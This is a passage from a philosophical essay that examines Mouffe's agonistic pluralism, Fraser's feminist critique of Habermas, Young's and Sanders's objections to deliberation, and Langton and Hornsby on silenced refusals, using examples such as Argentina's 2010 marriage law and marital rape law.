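Mouffe's last premise is that closing a debate excludes something. Until 2010, Argentine law reserved marriage for a man and a woman. For most of that time, nobody had to argue against same-sex marriage, because nearly everyone would have thought that two men who asked to marry had misunderstood the word "marry". Mouffe would call this hegemony, and it would be hard to describe how same-sex couples were excluded without some such concept. Campaigners eventually opened the question to debate, and in July 2010 the Senate voted 33 to 27 to let same-sex couples marry.

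The new law also ruled out keeping marriage as it had been and creating the separate civil unions that some senators preferred. But the old law had excluded people from a legal status, and the consensus behind it had long kept their claim out of the discussion. Opponents of the new law argued their case and lost a vote. They kept their own marriages and could go on campaigning for repeal. Habermas can accept that every decision rules out options, because the presuppositions of argument require only that the discussion exclude nobody with a relevant contribution.

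Mouffe argues separately that people can form an "us" only by marking off a "them". This is true of many political groups, but "they" may simply be people whom the matter doesn't concern. The residents of one street who agree on a parking scheme form a different group from the residents of the next street without necessarily wronging them.

Vidiella uses the Argentine debate against Mouffe. In a published letter, Cardinal Jorge Bergoglio, then head of the Catholic Church in Argentina and later Pope Francis, called the bill an attack on God's plan and a move by "the father of lies". Vidiella thinks the letter shows the danger of Mouffe's advice to mobilize passions. In her view, the reasonable course was to debate the bill in terms of rights, as many groups on both sides did, including religious ones. She stresses that Habermas lets participants introduce any subject and any point of view,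 whereas Rawls asks citizens to leave out religious arguments when they debate basic rights.

But Vidiella also expects people to translate their demands into interests that everyone could share. A believer who opposes the bill because God ordained marriage can perhaps find a translation, such as an argument about the welfare of children, but it won't be her reason. So a debate about rights favours some participants over others. This may be justified in a country with many faiths, and Mouffe accepts that a democracy has to limit the kinds of confrontation it treats as legitimate. She asks people to defend such limits as political choices rather than as requirements of reason or morality, and to take responsibility for what the limits exclude. This is the most persuasive part of her essay, and it doesn't depend on showing that consensus is impossible.

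### Enemies, adversaries and converts

Mouffe distinguishes "the political" from "politics". The political is the antagonism that can break out in any human relationship. Here she follows Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and member of the Nazi party, who defined the political by the distinction between friend and enemy. Politics consists of the practices and institutions with which people try to establish order despite this antagonism. Mouffe expects that antagonism will never disappear, so she wants democratic institutions to turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She calls this form of conflict agonism.

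By this standard, Bergoglio's letter is a poor example of what Mouffe recommends. It attributes the bill to the devil, which makes the bill's supporters his dupes rather than people with a legitimate case. Vidiella complains that Mouffe cannot distinguish reasonable from unreasonable ways of asserting an identity, and can only watch to see which passions win. This is a little unfair, since Mouffe can object that the letter treats adversaries as enemies.

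Passions matter to Mouffe because she thinks people become democrats much more by identifying with democratic values than by hearing arguments for them. When politicians put too much weight on consensus and avoid confrontation, she expects voters to become apathetic or to look for a collective identity elsewhere, for example in religious or ethnic fundamentalism. She connects the growth of the far right in Europe with people's feeling that the traditional parties no longer represent their interests. These claims are plausible but empirical, and the essay gives little evidence for them. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024) compares her general account of conflict with sociological theories and concludes that she underestimates the mechanisms and effects of conflicts.

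Mouffe accepts that adversaries can compromise, but she regards compromise as a temporary respite. Adversaries also occasionally change sides, which she says is more like a conversion than rational persuasion. She compares it to the way scientists adopt a new paradigm according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn later stressed that scientists have good reasons for such changes, even if the reasons don't compel everybody at once. Political changes of mind can be like that too. Imagine a Catholic senator who opposed the marriage bill until a colleague reminded him that Argentina had allowed divorce since 1987, against the Church's teaching, and that he had never tried to repeal it. He evidently already accepted that civil marriage is different from the sacrament. It might take a year and the influence of a gay nephew for him to change his mind, and he might feel afterwards that he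 had become a different sort of Catholic. But the argument would still have helped persuade him, and it started from things he already believed.

In *Deliberative democracy in divided societies*, the political theorist John Dryzek (2005) wants to keep persuasion in this wide sense. According to Boomsma (2018), in *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism*, Dryzek welcomes rhetoric, testimony, gossip and jokes as long as they make people reflect, coerce nobody and connect a particular experience to a general principle. The nephew would meet these conditions. Dryzek also sees a tension in Mouffe's view, because she wants people to bring their core identities into the debate but needs those identities to be loose enough for enemies to become adversaries. Boomsma answers that for Mouffe identities have no core and change along with the relations between groups. That removes the inconsistency, but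 people can cling to an identity even if it arose by accident, and we still don't know what would make them let go of it.

### What adversaries have to agree on

Mouffe concedes that adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality and accept the procedures that govern their conflict. Her critics ask how this common ground differs from the consensus she calls impossible.

Mouffe's best answer is that this consensus is a "conflictual consensus". Everyone endorses liberty and equality, but conservatives, social democrats, neoliberals and radical democrats interpret them differently, and whichever interpretation prevails does so temporarily and at the expense of the others. Fuat Gürsözlü, in a defence of Mouffe that Knops sets out and rejects, adds that the agreement on democratic values is itself hegemonic and that she never claimed otherwise. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic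 Project*, compares adversaries to chess players who accept the same rules but have different philosophies of how to play. This comparison makes her theory look better than it is, because adversaries also argue about what equality means, which is close to arguing about the rules.

Wittgenstein's point about judgments also raises a problem for Mouffe's own theory. American segregationists professed equality too, as "separate but equal". If professing equality is enough to make people adversaries, the segregationists were adversaries. If it isn't, adversaries must also agree about what equality requires in some cases, so their consensus has more content than Mouffe usually gives it. She could accept this and say that people acquire these shared judgments by living under democratic institutions, not by argument. Habermas would call the result a normatively secured consensus and ask whether it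 could survive examination, and nothing in Mouffe's theory prevents people from examining it.

Eva Erman, another defender of deliberation, argues in a 2009 article summarized by Boomsma that two parties cannot be in conflict without some shared idea of what is at stake. She infers that deliberation, by which she means speech that raises validity claims, is part of what makes conflict possible. Boomsma rightly replies that such shared understanding is different from political agreement. Two armies fighting over a river both know that they want it, but this brings them no closer to sharing it. Each may also have learned what the other wanted by watching its troops, without any deliberation. Erman's stronger point is that conflicts change as people take part in them, so nobody can know beforehand which ones will prove permanent.

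Jones is largely sympathetic to Mouffe but thinks she never explains why enemies would agree to become adversaries. The change would help deeply divided societies most, but people there will find it hardest to make. It is also unclear what should happen to those who refuse. Mouffe writes that the category of enemy still applies to people who reject the conflictual consensus. Jones reports that in a 2011 lecture at the University of Kent she suggested excluding them, without making clear whether she meant their views or their rights as citizens. He would leave groups such as the Amish alone unless they grew large enough to endanger social stability. Mouffe's democracy might therefore exclude as many people as Habermas's, although she is more candid about the exclusion.

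### Legitimacy and successful power

Mouffe writes that any power that has imposed itself must have seemed legitimate to somebody, and that legitimacy rests on some form of successful power. She denies that this makes all power legitimate, but Vidiella doubts that Mouffe can consistently deny it. If the legitimate order is simply the one that won, Vidiella argues, Mouffe has reduced validity to fact and can no longer say why anyone should fight subordination or deepen democracy. Allyn Fives, another critic whom Knops discusses, likewise thinks that Mouffe has no way to tell good political positions from bad ones.

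Obracaj (2015) replies that these critics expect Mouffe to derive her values from the theory of hegemony, which she never set out to do. He regards the theory as a useful instrument. This defence is fair, though limited. Epidemiologists can consistently hold that disease is bad without deriving that judgement from their models of contagion.

But if the theory is only an instrument, people with quite different values can use it. Schmitt also thought that conflict was inescapable, and he concluded that liberal democracy was doomed. Mouffe hopes to save liberal democracy using much of the same analysis, so the analysis alone gives no one a reason to follow one of them over the other. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, similarly concludes that the argument from pluralism does not support agonistic theories in general without further normative commitments. Mouffe would have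 to give reasons for those commitments to people who don't yet share them, or else hope to convert those people.

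## Fraser on the family, gender and mixed motives

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser opens "What's Critical about Critical Theory?" (1985) by declaring her political commitments. She takes from Karl Marx the idea that a critical theory should provide "the self-clarification of the struggles and wishes of the age". She counts the women's movement among the main struggles of her own age and asks how far Habermas's theory helps people to understand it. His *The Theory of Communicative Action* contains almost nothing about gender apart from a short discussion of feminism as a social movement, so Fraser works out what his categories imply about the family. Johanna Meehan reprinted the essay in *Feminists Read Habermas* (1995), with a reply by the political theorist Jean Cohen.

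### Two readings of one contrast

Habermas's division of society into lifeworld and system rests on a contrast between two kinds of setting. He calls the family socially integrated, because its members rely on some agreement, spoken or unspoken, about norms and aims. He calls a market system-integrated, because people there calculate their own advantage and their actions fit together in ways nobody need have intended. Fraser distinguishes two readings of this contrast. On the absolute reading, markets and offices involve no agreement or moral norms, and families involve no calculation about money or power. On the degree reading, all these settings involve agreement, norms and calculation, and differ only in the proportions.

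Fraser argues that only the degree reading is defensible. Buyers and sellers share ideas about fair exchange and about what people may sell. Managers and their subordinates also rely on norms, even if they reached their consensus unfairly. Anthropologists who once took gifts for pure expressions of solidarity have found a good deal of calculation in them. Research on how couples make decisions and handle money, and on husbands who beat their wives, supports Fraser's description of families as places of calculation, of usually exploitative exchanges of labour, cash and sex, and often of coercion and violence.

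Suppose an employee agrees to stay at the office until eight. He phones his wife, who leaves her own job early to collect the children, as she did last time. She wants to see them, and she believes that a mother should be there for her children. She also knows that his salary pays the mortgage and that he sulks when she complains. Her decision involves both shared values and calculation, so an observer who cited only one would explain only part of it.

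Habermas says he intends the degree reading, but Fraser sets this aside and examines how he uses the contrast. For instance, he holds that modern societies can leave the production of goods to markets and bureaucracies, but can't do the same with raising children without "pathological" results, because child-rearing passes on meanings and norms. Fraser answers that raising children also includes feeding, bathing and protecting them, and that paid work also passes on meanings and shapes people's identities. She knows of no evidence that children from commercial day-care centres turn out worse than suburban children raised by full-time mothers.

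Habermas treats the welfare state similarly. He regards reforms of family law as more dangerous than reforms of the workplace because they bring money and official power into an area that needs agreement. Fraser objects to "the assumed virginity of the domestic sphere with respect to money and power". If a husband already controls the household's money, a law that gives his wife a claim to some of it does not introduce money into the marriage. Looking back on the essay in *Fortunes of Feminism*, Fraser (2013) writes that Habermas ended up casting doubt on feminist campaigns to extend the rights of women and children. These passages are good evidence that he relied on the absolute reading where his conclusions depended on it, despite what he said about degrees.

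### Cohen's defence of the contrast

Cohen agrees that Habermas was blind to gender, but she blames how he applied his categories and wants to keep them. In her reply in Meehan's collection, she says that every type of action occurs in every institution, as Habermas often stated. The contrast between settings concerns only where "the weight of coordination" lies. A shop can replace haggling with price tags without losing anything essential, but people cannot create or revise norms, meanings and identities that way. For example, parents can pay a boy to apologize to his sister, but the payment won't make him understand why he should.

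Day care in itself therefore doesn't worry Cohen. A nursery pays its staff and keeps accounts, but its work is still largely talking to children and looking after them, and it fails at this once its budget or procedures take over. She also thinks Habermas's contrast helps distinguish good welfare reforms from bad ones. A law that protects trade unions lets workers act together, whereas a benefit that comes with a social worker who tells a single mother how to run her household turns her into an isolated client and does little to help her settle anything with the people around her. Cohen doesn't object to new rights within families, but she asks which rights and benefits leave people better able to deal with one another, a question Fraser could hardly object to.

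This defence saves the contrast by adopting the degree reading, but Habermas can then no longer infer from people being at home that they coordinate by free agreement. Cohen also gives no way of measuring which kind of coordination predominates, which would be hard to do in the case of the couple with the mortgage.

### From settings to actions

Fraser's argument is about settings, whereas Habermas distinguishes communicative from strategic action by the attitudes of the people acting. Settings can differ in degree even if actions differ in kind, just as one forest can have more conifers than another although every tree either is or isn't a conifer. So Fraser's finding that families contain strategic action doesn't show that communicative action is strategic too. She also needs Habermas's distinction herself, because she has to tell agreement from calculation to find both in the same household.

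Fraser's argument would threaten the distinction between types of action if a single reply could have mixed motives, for example if the wife's reply on the telephone was both an honest acceptance of a reason and an attempt to avoid a quarrel. It may well have been both. Habermas lets speakers have further aims as long as they pursue them openly through understanding, which covers her wish to see the children but probably not her fear of her husband's sulking. Fraser doesn't examine motives within a single reply.

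Fraser does come closer to Habermas's theory of action in an endnote about terminology. She says he sometimes uses "communicative action" for everything that people coordinate through shared norms, and sometimes only for what they coordinate through explicit agreement reached in dialogue. The wider sense includes many agreements that nobody has ever discussed, and Fraser looks for power in those agreements.

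### Agreements that nobody has examined

Habermas distinguishes normatively secured agreement, which is inherited from custom, from communicatively achieved agreement, which is reached in free and fair discussion. Fraser finds this distinction among the most useful in his work and uses it to describe the male-headed household. She argues that husbands and wives there often agree, but that their agreement is suspect because they either never thought about it or reached it in an unfair conversation. She cites studies of couples in which men tended to control the topics while women did more to keep the conversation going.

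Fraser thinks Habermas fails to stress that actions resting on such a consensus are "actions regulated by power". He tends to reserve the word "power" for bureaucracies. She calls this a grave mistake and proposes to distinguish several kinds of power, including the domestic power of husbands.

The couple with the mortgage never discussed who should collect the children. Her job is more flexible, so it seems obvious that she should. But she chose a flexible job because she expected to have children to collect, and he earns more partly because of an old assumption that a man's wage should support a wife and children. Fraser recalls that trade unions in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries fought for this "family wage", which helped to justify paying women less for comparable work. The arrangement can therefore look like common sense to both partners, although the wife would be much worse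 off than the husband if they fell out over it. Habermas describes the family as exchanging labour for wages through the roles of worker and consumer, but Fraser points out that he leaves out the person who brings up the future workers.

An unexamined agreement need not depend on power. The same couple may eat at seven because both their families did, and either could propose eight o'clock without risking anything. Asking what happens to the person who questions a custom can help show whether power is involved. Fraser does not state this test, but it fits her examples and avoids treating habit itself as domination.

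Cohen concedes that Fraser "does a real service" by pointing out what Habermas's account of power leaves out. Cohen suggests that gender works as a code through which people exercise power in ordinary talk. The code expands what some people can say and do, restricts others, and stops people from questioning what everyone calls natural. Unlike money, which can settle a transaction without the parties agreeing on anything but the price, a gender code works only as long as people accept certain claims about what is true and right, so they can also dispute those claims. Cohen adds that anyone who criticizes a family as unjust must assume that its members ought to deal with each other through communication.

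Her suggestion helps Habermas because it explains why women can argue their way out of such arrangements. But it also means power can work through validity claims as well as bypass them. When the wife accepts that a mother should be there, she accepts a claim to rightness, as his theory describes, and her acceptance keeps her in the weaker position.

Fraser's remedy comes from Habermas. She thinks emancipation depends above all on replacing normatively secured agreements with communicatively achieved ones, in offices and government as well as at home. She disagrees with him mainly about where communicatively achieved agreements are missing.

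### When "no" does not count as a refusal

For Habermas, a citizen takes part in debate and helps to form public opinion. This requires other people to treat the citizen's "yes" as acceptance and "no" as refusal. Fraser, drawing on the political theorist Carole Pateman, argues that women often lacked this standing even where they could vote. When she wrote in 1985, most jurisdictions did not recognize rape within marriage, so a husband could lawfully disregard his wife's refusal. Outside marriage, the outcome of a rape trial often depended on whether a "reasonable man" would have assumed that the woman consented, and many people, including lawyers, believed that women say "no" when they mean "yes". Pateman asked how women can join a debate among citizens if others consistently reinterpret their words about consent.

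A "yes" is evidence of agreement only if the speaker could have said "no" and had it count. If a man will take a woman to have agreed whatever she says, his report that she agreed is no evidence that she did, even when she did. Habermas's theory explains the problem, since a hearer who can't refuse a claim hasn't accepted it either. But the presuppositions of argument, as people usually state them, would not reveal it, because the woman is present, may speak, and says what she means. Philosophers of language later developed this observation into a theory of silencing.

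Fraser's step from sexual consent to citizenship is less secure. A juror who discounts a woman's refusal of sex might still take her objection to a new tax at face value, so Fraser would need evidence that people who discount women's refusals of sex also discount their political views. The law has also changed. England's highest court abolished the marital exemption for rape in 1991, and by 1993 every American state had made rape within marriage a crime in at least some circumstances.

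A later case shows that the difficulty has outlived those laws. *Habermas's Concept of the Public Sphere and the New Feminist Agenda* (Lara, 2019) describes the trial of a group of men who attacked a young woman in Pamplona, Spain, in 2016. The court convicted them of sexual abuse rather than the more serious crime of sexual assault because she had shown no signs of fighting back. Under that reasoning, the gravity of the offence depended more on her resistance than on her lack of consent. The verdict set off large protests, and in 2019 Spain's Supreme Court found the men guilty of rape.

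### Speaking as if everyone were equal

Fraser turned to political debate in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), five years after her essay on the family. Habermas's first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), had described how private people in early modern Europe began to meet to discuss public affairs and to demand that governments answer to public opinion. Participants were supposed to set aside differences of birth and fortune and speak as if they were equals. Habermas knew that these discussions excluded women and propertyless men, but he regarded this as a failure to live up to a good idea.

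Fraser draws on historians who took a darker view. Joan Landes found that French republicans cultivated a plain, "manly" style of public speech in contrast to that of the aristocratic salons, where women had influence. According to Geoff Eley, the clubs and societies of France, England and Germany helped bourgeois men set themselves apart from the nobility above them and the common people below. These men presented their discussions as open to everyone, and by mastering the manners of such discussion they also showed that they were fit to rule.

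Governments later removed most of the formal exclusions, but Fraser argues that this was not enough, because people do not become equal by agreeing to talk as if they were. She notes that in faculty meetings men interrupt women more than women interrupt men, men take more and longer turns, and colleagues ignore women's comments more often than men's. She quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who writes that members of subordinate groups sometimes cannot find the right words, and that when they do, they are "heard to say 'yes' when what they have said is 'no'". Mansbridge is writing about deliberation in general, but Pateman had made the same complaint about the bedroom and the courtroom.

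Fraser concludes that setting inequality aside in a discussion usually favours those who are already better off. An examiner may sincerely promise to ignore the names on exam scripts, but a university that worries about bias removes them. People who meet face to face can't remove their accents or their sex, so they keep reacting to each other's. Fraser thinks that in most cases the participants should raise the inequality openly, which she notes is in the spirit of Habermas's later discourse ethics.

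Her diagnosis is more convincing than this remedy. If a chairman announces that the two cleaners on the committee may feel intimidated by the professors, the cleaners probably won't find it easier to speak. But Fraser also holds that people can take part as equals only if society no longer produces relations of dominance and subordination, which would require rough economic equality, though not identical incomes. She admits that no existing society meets this condition, but she still asks which arrangements would come closer to it, a question that makes no sense if Mouffe is right about consensus.

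### Publics of their own

Fraser argues that an unequal society needs several publics. If there were only one, members of subordinate groups could work out what they want only in front of the people who dominate them. She uses the term "subaltern counterpublics" for the places where such groups talk among themselves and develop their own accounts of their interests and needs. Her main example is late-twentieth-century American feminism, with its journals, bookshops, publishers, conferences and local meetings. Women in this movement coined terms such as "sexism", "sexual harassment", "date rape" and "the double shift".

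A woman who leaves her paid job early to work at home might hear a colleague describe this as a double shift and realize that other couples have the same arrangement. She may decide to keep it, but she and her husband can now discuss it. Views of domestic violence changed in a similar way on a larger scale. Most people considered it a private matter between a few unhappy couples until feminists, after years of argument, persuaded them that it was widespread and a public concern. Fraser infers that nobody should rule a subject out of public debate in advance for being private.

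Fraser grants that some counterpublics are hostile to democracy and that others exclude people in their own ways. She also argues that a counterpublic cannot be a mere enclave, because speaking as a member of a public means addressing an ever wider audience. That is true by definition, but it leaves open how many actual groups meet the definition, since some may withdraw for good and talk only to people who agree with them. The history of feminism shows that a separate public can widen the general debate, but success on this scale may be unusual.

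Even in a society without such inequalities, Fraser would want several publics if the society contained several cultures, because no newspaper or assembly suits every way of speaking equally well. This sounds like Mouffe's argument about forms of life, but Fraser treats it as an empirical question whether people from different cultures share enough to persuade one another with reasons, and she sees no reason in principle why they couldn't. She thinks they can learn the necessary skills with practice, and that most people belong to more than one group.

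### Habermas's concessions

Fraser's essay reappeared in Craig Calhoun's edited volume *Habermas and the Public Sphere* (1992), alongside Habermas's "Further Reflections on the Public Sphere". Habermas admitted that he had underestimated the publics that common people formed for themselves, and that several publics had existed side by side from the start. He also accepted that the exclusion of women differed from that of poor men in that it had helped to determine the structure of the public sphere and its relation to private life. A poor man might acquire property and join the discussion as it stood, whereas the men who took part depended on wives who stayed at home.

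Habermas denied that this discredits the ideal. He argued that people who protested against their exclusion appealed to the rights of equality and inclusion that the bourgeois public had itself proclaimed. The labour movement and the women's movement could use that public's language against it, and they changed it from within. He contrasted this with exclusion as Foucault describes it, where insiders and outsiders have no common language for arguing with each other.

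This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the ideal was only an instrument of domination, but such a correction can take a long time. The Jacobins closed women's political clubs in 1793, four years after the Declaration of the Rights of Man, and French women first voted in 1945. Habermas corrected himself faster. Cohen writes that Habermas's later book on law made up for his earlier blindness to gender, and Lara finds that he followed the feminist debates and widened his idea of the public sphere. In 2014, Dahlberg argued in *The Habermasian Public Sphere and Exclusion* that Habermas's followers had already dealt with exclusion in many ways, and that their main remaining disagreement with poststructuralist critics was about how to ground the ideal.

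Unlike critics who reject Habermas's account, Fraser begins her 1990 essay from the premise that "something like Habermas's idea of the public sphere is indispensable", and she wants women to be able to take part in discussion on a par with men. She cannot accept the strongest form of the claim that power enters all discourse, which leaves no difference between an agreement that people reach for good reasons and one that power has produced. In 2013 she did call the categories of public and private "gender- and power-saturated", but she meant that people have fought over where to draw the line between them and can go on doing so. She had earlier criticized Foucault for lacking a standard by which to judge forms of power. Her own standard requires a difference between a couple who have talked over who collects the children, when either of them could have refused, and a couple whose arrangement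 results from custom and the need to pay the mortgage.

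## Feminist critics on the rules of argument and on being heard

Fraser wanted women to take part in public discussion on a par with men. The American political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders asked whether the kind of discussion its defenders described already favoured some participants. In "Communication and the Other" (1996), Young argues that theorists of deliberative democracy modelled good discussion on parliaments, courts and scientific debate, where people expect a speaker to state a general claim, move in order from premises to conclusion, and keep calm. Young thinks that educated white men have had the most practice at speaking this way, and that listeners mistake their calm for objectivity. When a speaker cries, shouts or waves her arms, the same listeners conclude that she has lost control and pay less attention to what she says.

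Suppose a county holds a hearing on closing a rural maternity ward. A consultant shows that an ambulance reaches the next hospital in 35 minutes on average. A woman interrupts him, shouting that last January she gave birth in a lay-by on an icy road. The chairman says he is sorry to hear it and asks whether anyone has comments on the figures. Although it didn't sound like one, her story was a comment on the figures, because a yearly average doesn't show how long the drive takes in January.

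Young adds that some people grow up feeling entitled to speak and others don't, so a discussion could be free of threats and bribes and still be unequal. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), Sanders argues that even people who argue well may be ignored if listeners assume people like them have little to teach. More practice at arguing won't help them much, because the listeners are at fault. She also thinks that those who call for rational and moderate talk about the common good tend to shut out talk that is impassioned, extreme or about one group's interests.

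Young's chapter *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), likewise criticizes the demand that citizens set aside their local loyalties and affiliations when they deliberate. Those who make this demand think the only alternative is for self-interested groups to compete for whatever they can get. But the woman from the lay-by speaks as someone who lives at the far end of the valley, and because she lives there, she knows something the consultant doesn't. She is neither setting her affiliations aside nor competing for whatever she can get.

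### Greeting, rhetoric, stories and testimony

Young would keep argument but add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to it. Greeting includes saying good morning, shaking hands, giving compliments and offering food. It settles nothing, but it shows others that the speaker considers them worth talking to. Rhetoric includes the jokes, images and tone of voice a speaker uses to fit what she says to a particular audience. Storytelling can explain needs and values that listeners don't share. In Young's example, students in wheelchairs who ask their university for money to remove obstacles make their case largely by describing what they have to do to get through a day. She also suggests that the Lakota could use stories to explain to other South Dakotans why the Black Hills matter so much to them.

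Sanders proposes testimony, in which people would tell others about their own experience in their own way, without having to show that it serves a common purpose or leads to agreement. She wants a society to hear the full range of its members' views before anyone asks what those views have in common.

Defenders of deliberation have mostly replied by accepting these forms on certain conditions. Dryzek, who made a similar offer in his dispute with Mouffe, asks that they coerce nobody and connect a particular experience to something general. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, a Chinese-language article on the forms of communication that deliberation can use, also accepts rhetoric and narrative if they meet certain minimum norms. Wu treats a democracy as a system of many settings and argues that such speech can be useful in several of them. This helps answer the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who objected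 in the same volume as Young's essay that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling belong to everyday communication, and that legislatures and courts have to justify what they do with reasons that everyone can examine. For example, the county can listen to stories at the hearing and still give reasons in its written decision.

The woman from the lay-by would pass Dryzek's test. Her shouting forces nobody to agree, and her story supports a general point about winter roads. However, the test leaves it to her to connect the two, which is what people with less schooling in argument find hardest. The chairman could make the connection for her by asking how many births fall between December and March. It is only fair to apply the same test to the consultant, since a calm man with a slide of figures can also intimidate a room. Young acknowledged in her later book that people can manipulate others with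 stories and rhetoric as well as with arguments.

The presuppositions of argument do not mention tone of voice, but they do rule out excluding a relevant contribution, so Habermas can say that the chairman broke the rules by ignoring one. But the chairman decides what sounds like a reason, and the habits Young describes shape that decision. He is in much the same position as the biologists who ignored Mendel, except that here a little patience might be enough. Young's proposals would therefore do more to improve the kind of discussion Habermas wanted than to discredit it. Sanders is further from Habermas, since testimony need not aim at agreement. But the county has to keep the ward or close it, and if twenty people testify on each side, it will need some way of weighing what they said.

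### Saying "no" without refusing

The chairman at least understood that the woman was complaining. The philosophers Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby are interested in speakers who choose the right words and still don't manage to do what they meant to do with them. Their work in the 1990s uses Austin's theory of speech acts, which distinguishes three things that a woman may do when she says "no" to a man who wants sex:

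- She performs a locutionary act by uttering a word with its ordinary meaning.
- She performs an illocutionary act, refusing, in saying it.
- She performs a perlocutionary act if she stops him by saying it.

Each of these can fail. She may be too frightened to say anything. She may say "no", and he may understand that she is refusing and force her anyway. Or he may take her "no" for flirtation and not realize she is refusing. In "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993), Langton called this last failure illocutionary disablement, and argued that it silences a woman even though she has spoken.

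The argument depends on what Austin called uptake, a hearer's recognition of what act a speaker is performing. In an example from Hornsby's (2003) *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, someone warns a walker about a bull. The warning succeeds as long as the walker takes it as a warning, even if he doubts that there is a bull or walks into the field anyway. This is possible because people are disposed to recognize one another's speech as the speakers mean it, which Hornsby calls "reciprocity". Reciprocity can fail even when everyone means well. In an example that Langton and Hornsby take from the philosopher Donald Davidson, an actor sees a real fire and shouts "Fire!", but the audience thinks it is part of the play.

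Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, explains such failures with a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Some laws require or forbid actions and penalize people who disobey. Others give people the power to do things, such as marry or make a will, and an attempt by someone who doesn't meet the conditions has no legal effect. Before Britain allowed same-sex marriage, two men could exchange vows without committing an offence, but they wouldn't be married. Similarly, under the old English law on rape, a wife's "no" to her husband was void. So a law can silence people by forbidding them to speak or by depriving their words of effect, and a rule that enables some people to do something with words leaves others unable to do it.

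Langton suspects that social norms can disable speakers in the same way. She cites a 2013 study in which researchers in England showed teenagers a fictional case of three boys raping a girl of fourteen. The girl had said no, but some of the teenagers talked as if her clothes signaled consent, and one compared her top to a fire exit sign. These responses are disturbing but ambiguous evidence of failed uptake, because the teenagers also said it was her fault for wearing the top, and someone can blame a girl in this way while knowing that she refused. Langton grants that she still lacks an account of the social rules that empower ordinary speech. Her and Hornsby's original claim, that pornography teaches men not to recognize refusals, needs separate evidence, since men could fail to recognize them for many other reasons.

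### Does a failed refusal amount to consent?

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson objected in 1995 that the theory has an absurd consequence. If a woman who says "no" without uptake has not refused, he argued, then she has consented, and the man has not raped her.

Hornsby and Langton (1998), in *Free Speech and Illocution*, answer that Jacobson confuses failing to refuse with consenting. To consent, a person has to intend to consent, and this woman intended to refuse. A hearer who misunderstands her words does not turn them into consent. They add that a court may consider what the man believed when deciding whether to convict him, but that his belief is a separate question from what she did.

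That seems right. A man whose letter of resignation never arrives may not have resigned, but he hasn't agreed to stay for another year. The answer is still awkward, because most people would want to say that the woman refused and the man didn't listen. Hornsby and Langton accept that we may use verbs such as "warn" and "refuse" when a hearer misses the point, but they reserve "illocutionary act" for the cases that fully succeed. Another critic, Alexander Bird, holds that refusing doesn't require uptake, and Mikkola (2011), in *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal*, defends Hornsby and Langton against him. Much of that disagreement is about how to use the word "refuse". However we settle it, the woman tried to tell the man something and he didn't recognize what it was, which is enough for the argument about power.

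### What hearers owe to speakers

Habermas says that a hearer may accept or reject a speaker's claim. A man who mistakes a woman's refusal for flirtation has done neither, because he hasn't recognized that she is refusing. The theory of silencing therefore concerns whether a hearer recognizes what a speaker is doing, which has to happen before he can accept or reject her claim.

It supports Habermas in one way. A man may understand a woman and ignore her, or he may misunderstand her. If speech were only a means of affecting other people, her speech would have failed in the same way in both cases, since she didn't stop him. To tell the cases apart, we need the idea of a hearer who recognizes what a speaker is doing. Hornsby also treats this recognition as basic to the use of language, much as Habermas treats understanding.

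But reciprocity requires much less than communicative action. A mugger needs uptake too, since he fails to threaten anyone if his victim thinks he is joking. The man who understands a refusal and ignores it has given the woman all the recognition that reciprocity requires. At most, Hornsby's account supports the view that speakers need to be intelligible to each other before they can use language for anything else. Habermas also wants to show that using language commits speakers to seeking agreement, and he would need another argument for that.

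It is also unclear in what sense hearers owe speakers recognition. The theatre audience didn't wrong the actor by sitting still. Hornsby describes reciprocity as a feature of human life, but its being common doesn't make it a duty. She and Langton base an obligation on a political argument that a right to free speech should protect what people do in speaking and not just the sounds they make. No hearer can guarantee that he will understand, but he can take care where a mistake would be serious. A man who isn't sure what "no" means can stop and ask. This is close to Habermas's picture of people who are answerable to each other, but he thought they become answerable simply by talking, whereas Hornsby and Langton rely on a political principle that somebody might reject.

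Their argument also challenges Habermas's usual remedy for a doubtful agreement, which is further discussion. If a woman says "I mean it," the man may take this as part of the game too. Langton's example of a failed protest is *Ordeal*, in which Linda Marchiano described being forced to perform in pornographic films. People bought and sold the book as pornography. The failure was not complete, because other readers, including Langton, recognized the protest and said so. Fraser's separate publics are one place where a speaker may find people who understand her and can repeat her point to those who didn't.

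Insults raise a different difficulty because the problem arises when uptake succeeds. Hornsby points out that English has contemptuous words for black people that have no equivalent for white people, and that similar gaps exist for women and men and for gay and straight people. The person insulted can't help understanding such a word. She can deny what the speaker said about her, but her denial doesn't take back the insult, and she has no comparable word to use on him. Habermas can say that she may also challenge his right to use the word, and others may support her. That has some value, but it comes after the insult, which the vocabulary they both inherited made easy for him to deliver.

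### How a speaker learns to judge

A better chairman might have helped the woman from the lay-by, and a more attentive man would have recognized a refusal. In both cases the speaker knew what she wanted to say. In *The Politics of Our Selves* (2008), the American philosopher Amy Allen asks how people become able to know what they want to say. She draws on Foucault's account of power and Judith Butler's work, and she thinks Habermas worries too little about how children learn to judge for themselves.

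For Habermas, autonomous people can give reasons for what they do and can step back from the norms they live by. He borrows his account of how they learn this partly from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead. In this account, a small child obeys her parents because they can punish or reward her. She gradually adopts their demands as her own and comes to see them as rules that hold for everyone in her group. Only later can she ask whether a rule deserves to hold, so, as Allen points out, she has to absorb her parents' authority before she can judge whether it is legitimate. Habermas admits this when he writes that the growing child finds the question of a norm's validity already answered before she can ask it.

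Habermas softens this by describing the relation between parent and child as reciprocal, since the child exchanges obedience for security and guidance. Allen replies that he uses "reciprocal" in two senses. In the first, each person contributes something and can imagine the other's point of view, which is true of parent and child but also of nearly all relationships, including most forms of domination. In the second, the two are equals who owe each other reasons, which parent and child are not. The child can't choose to obey someone else instead, and she needs her parents' love as well as their protection. Following Butler, Allen argues that a child will attach herself to a painful or subordinate identity rather than have no attachment at all.

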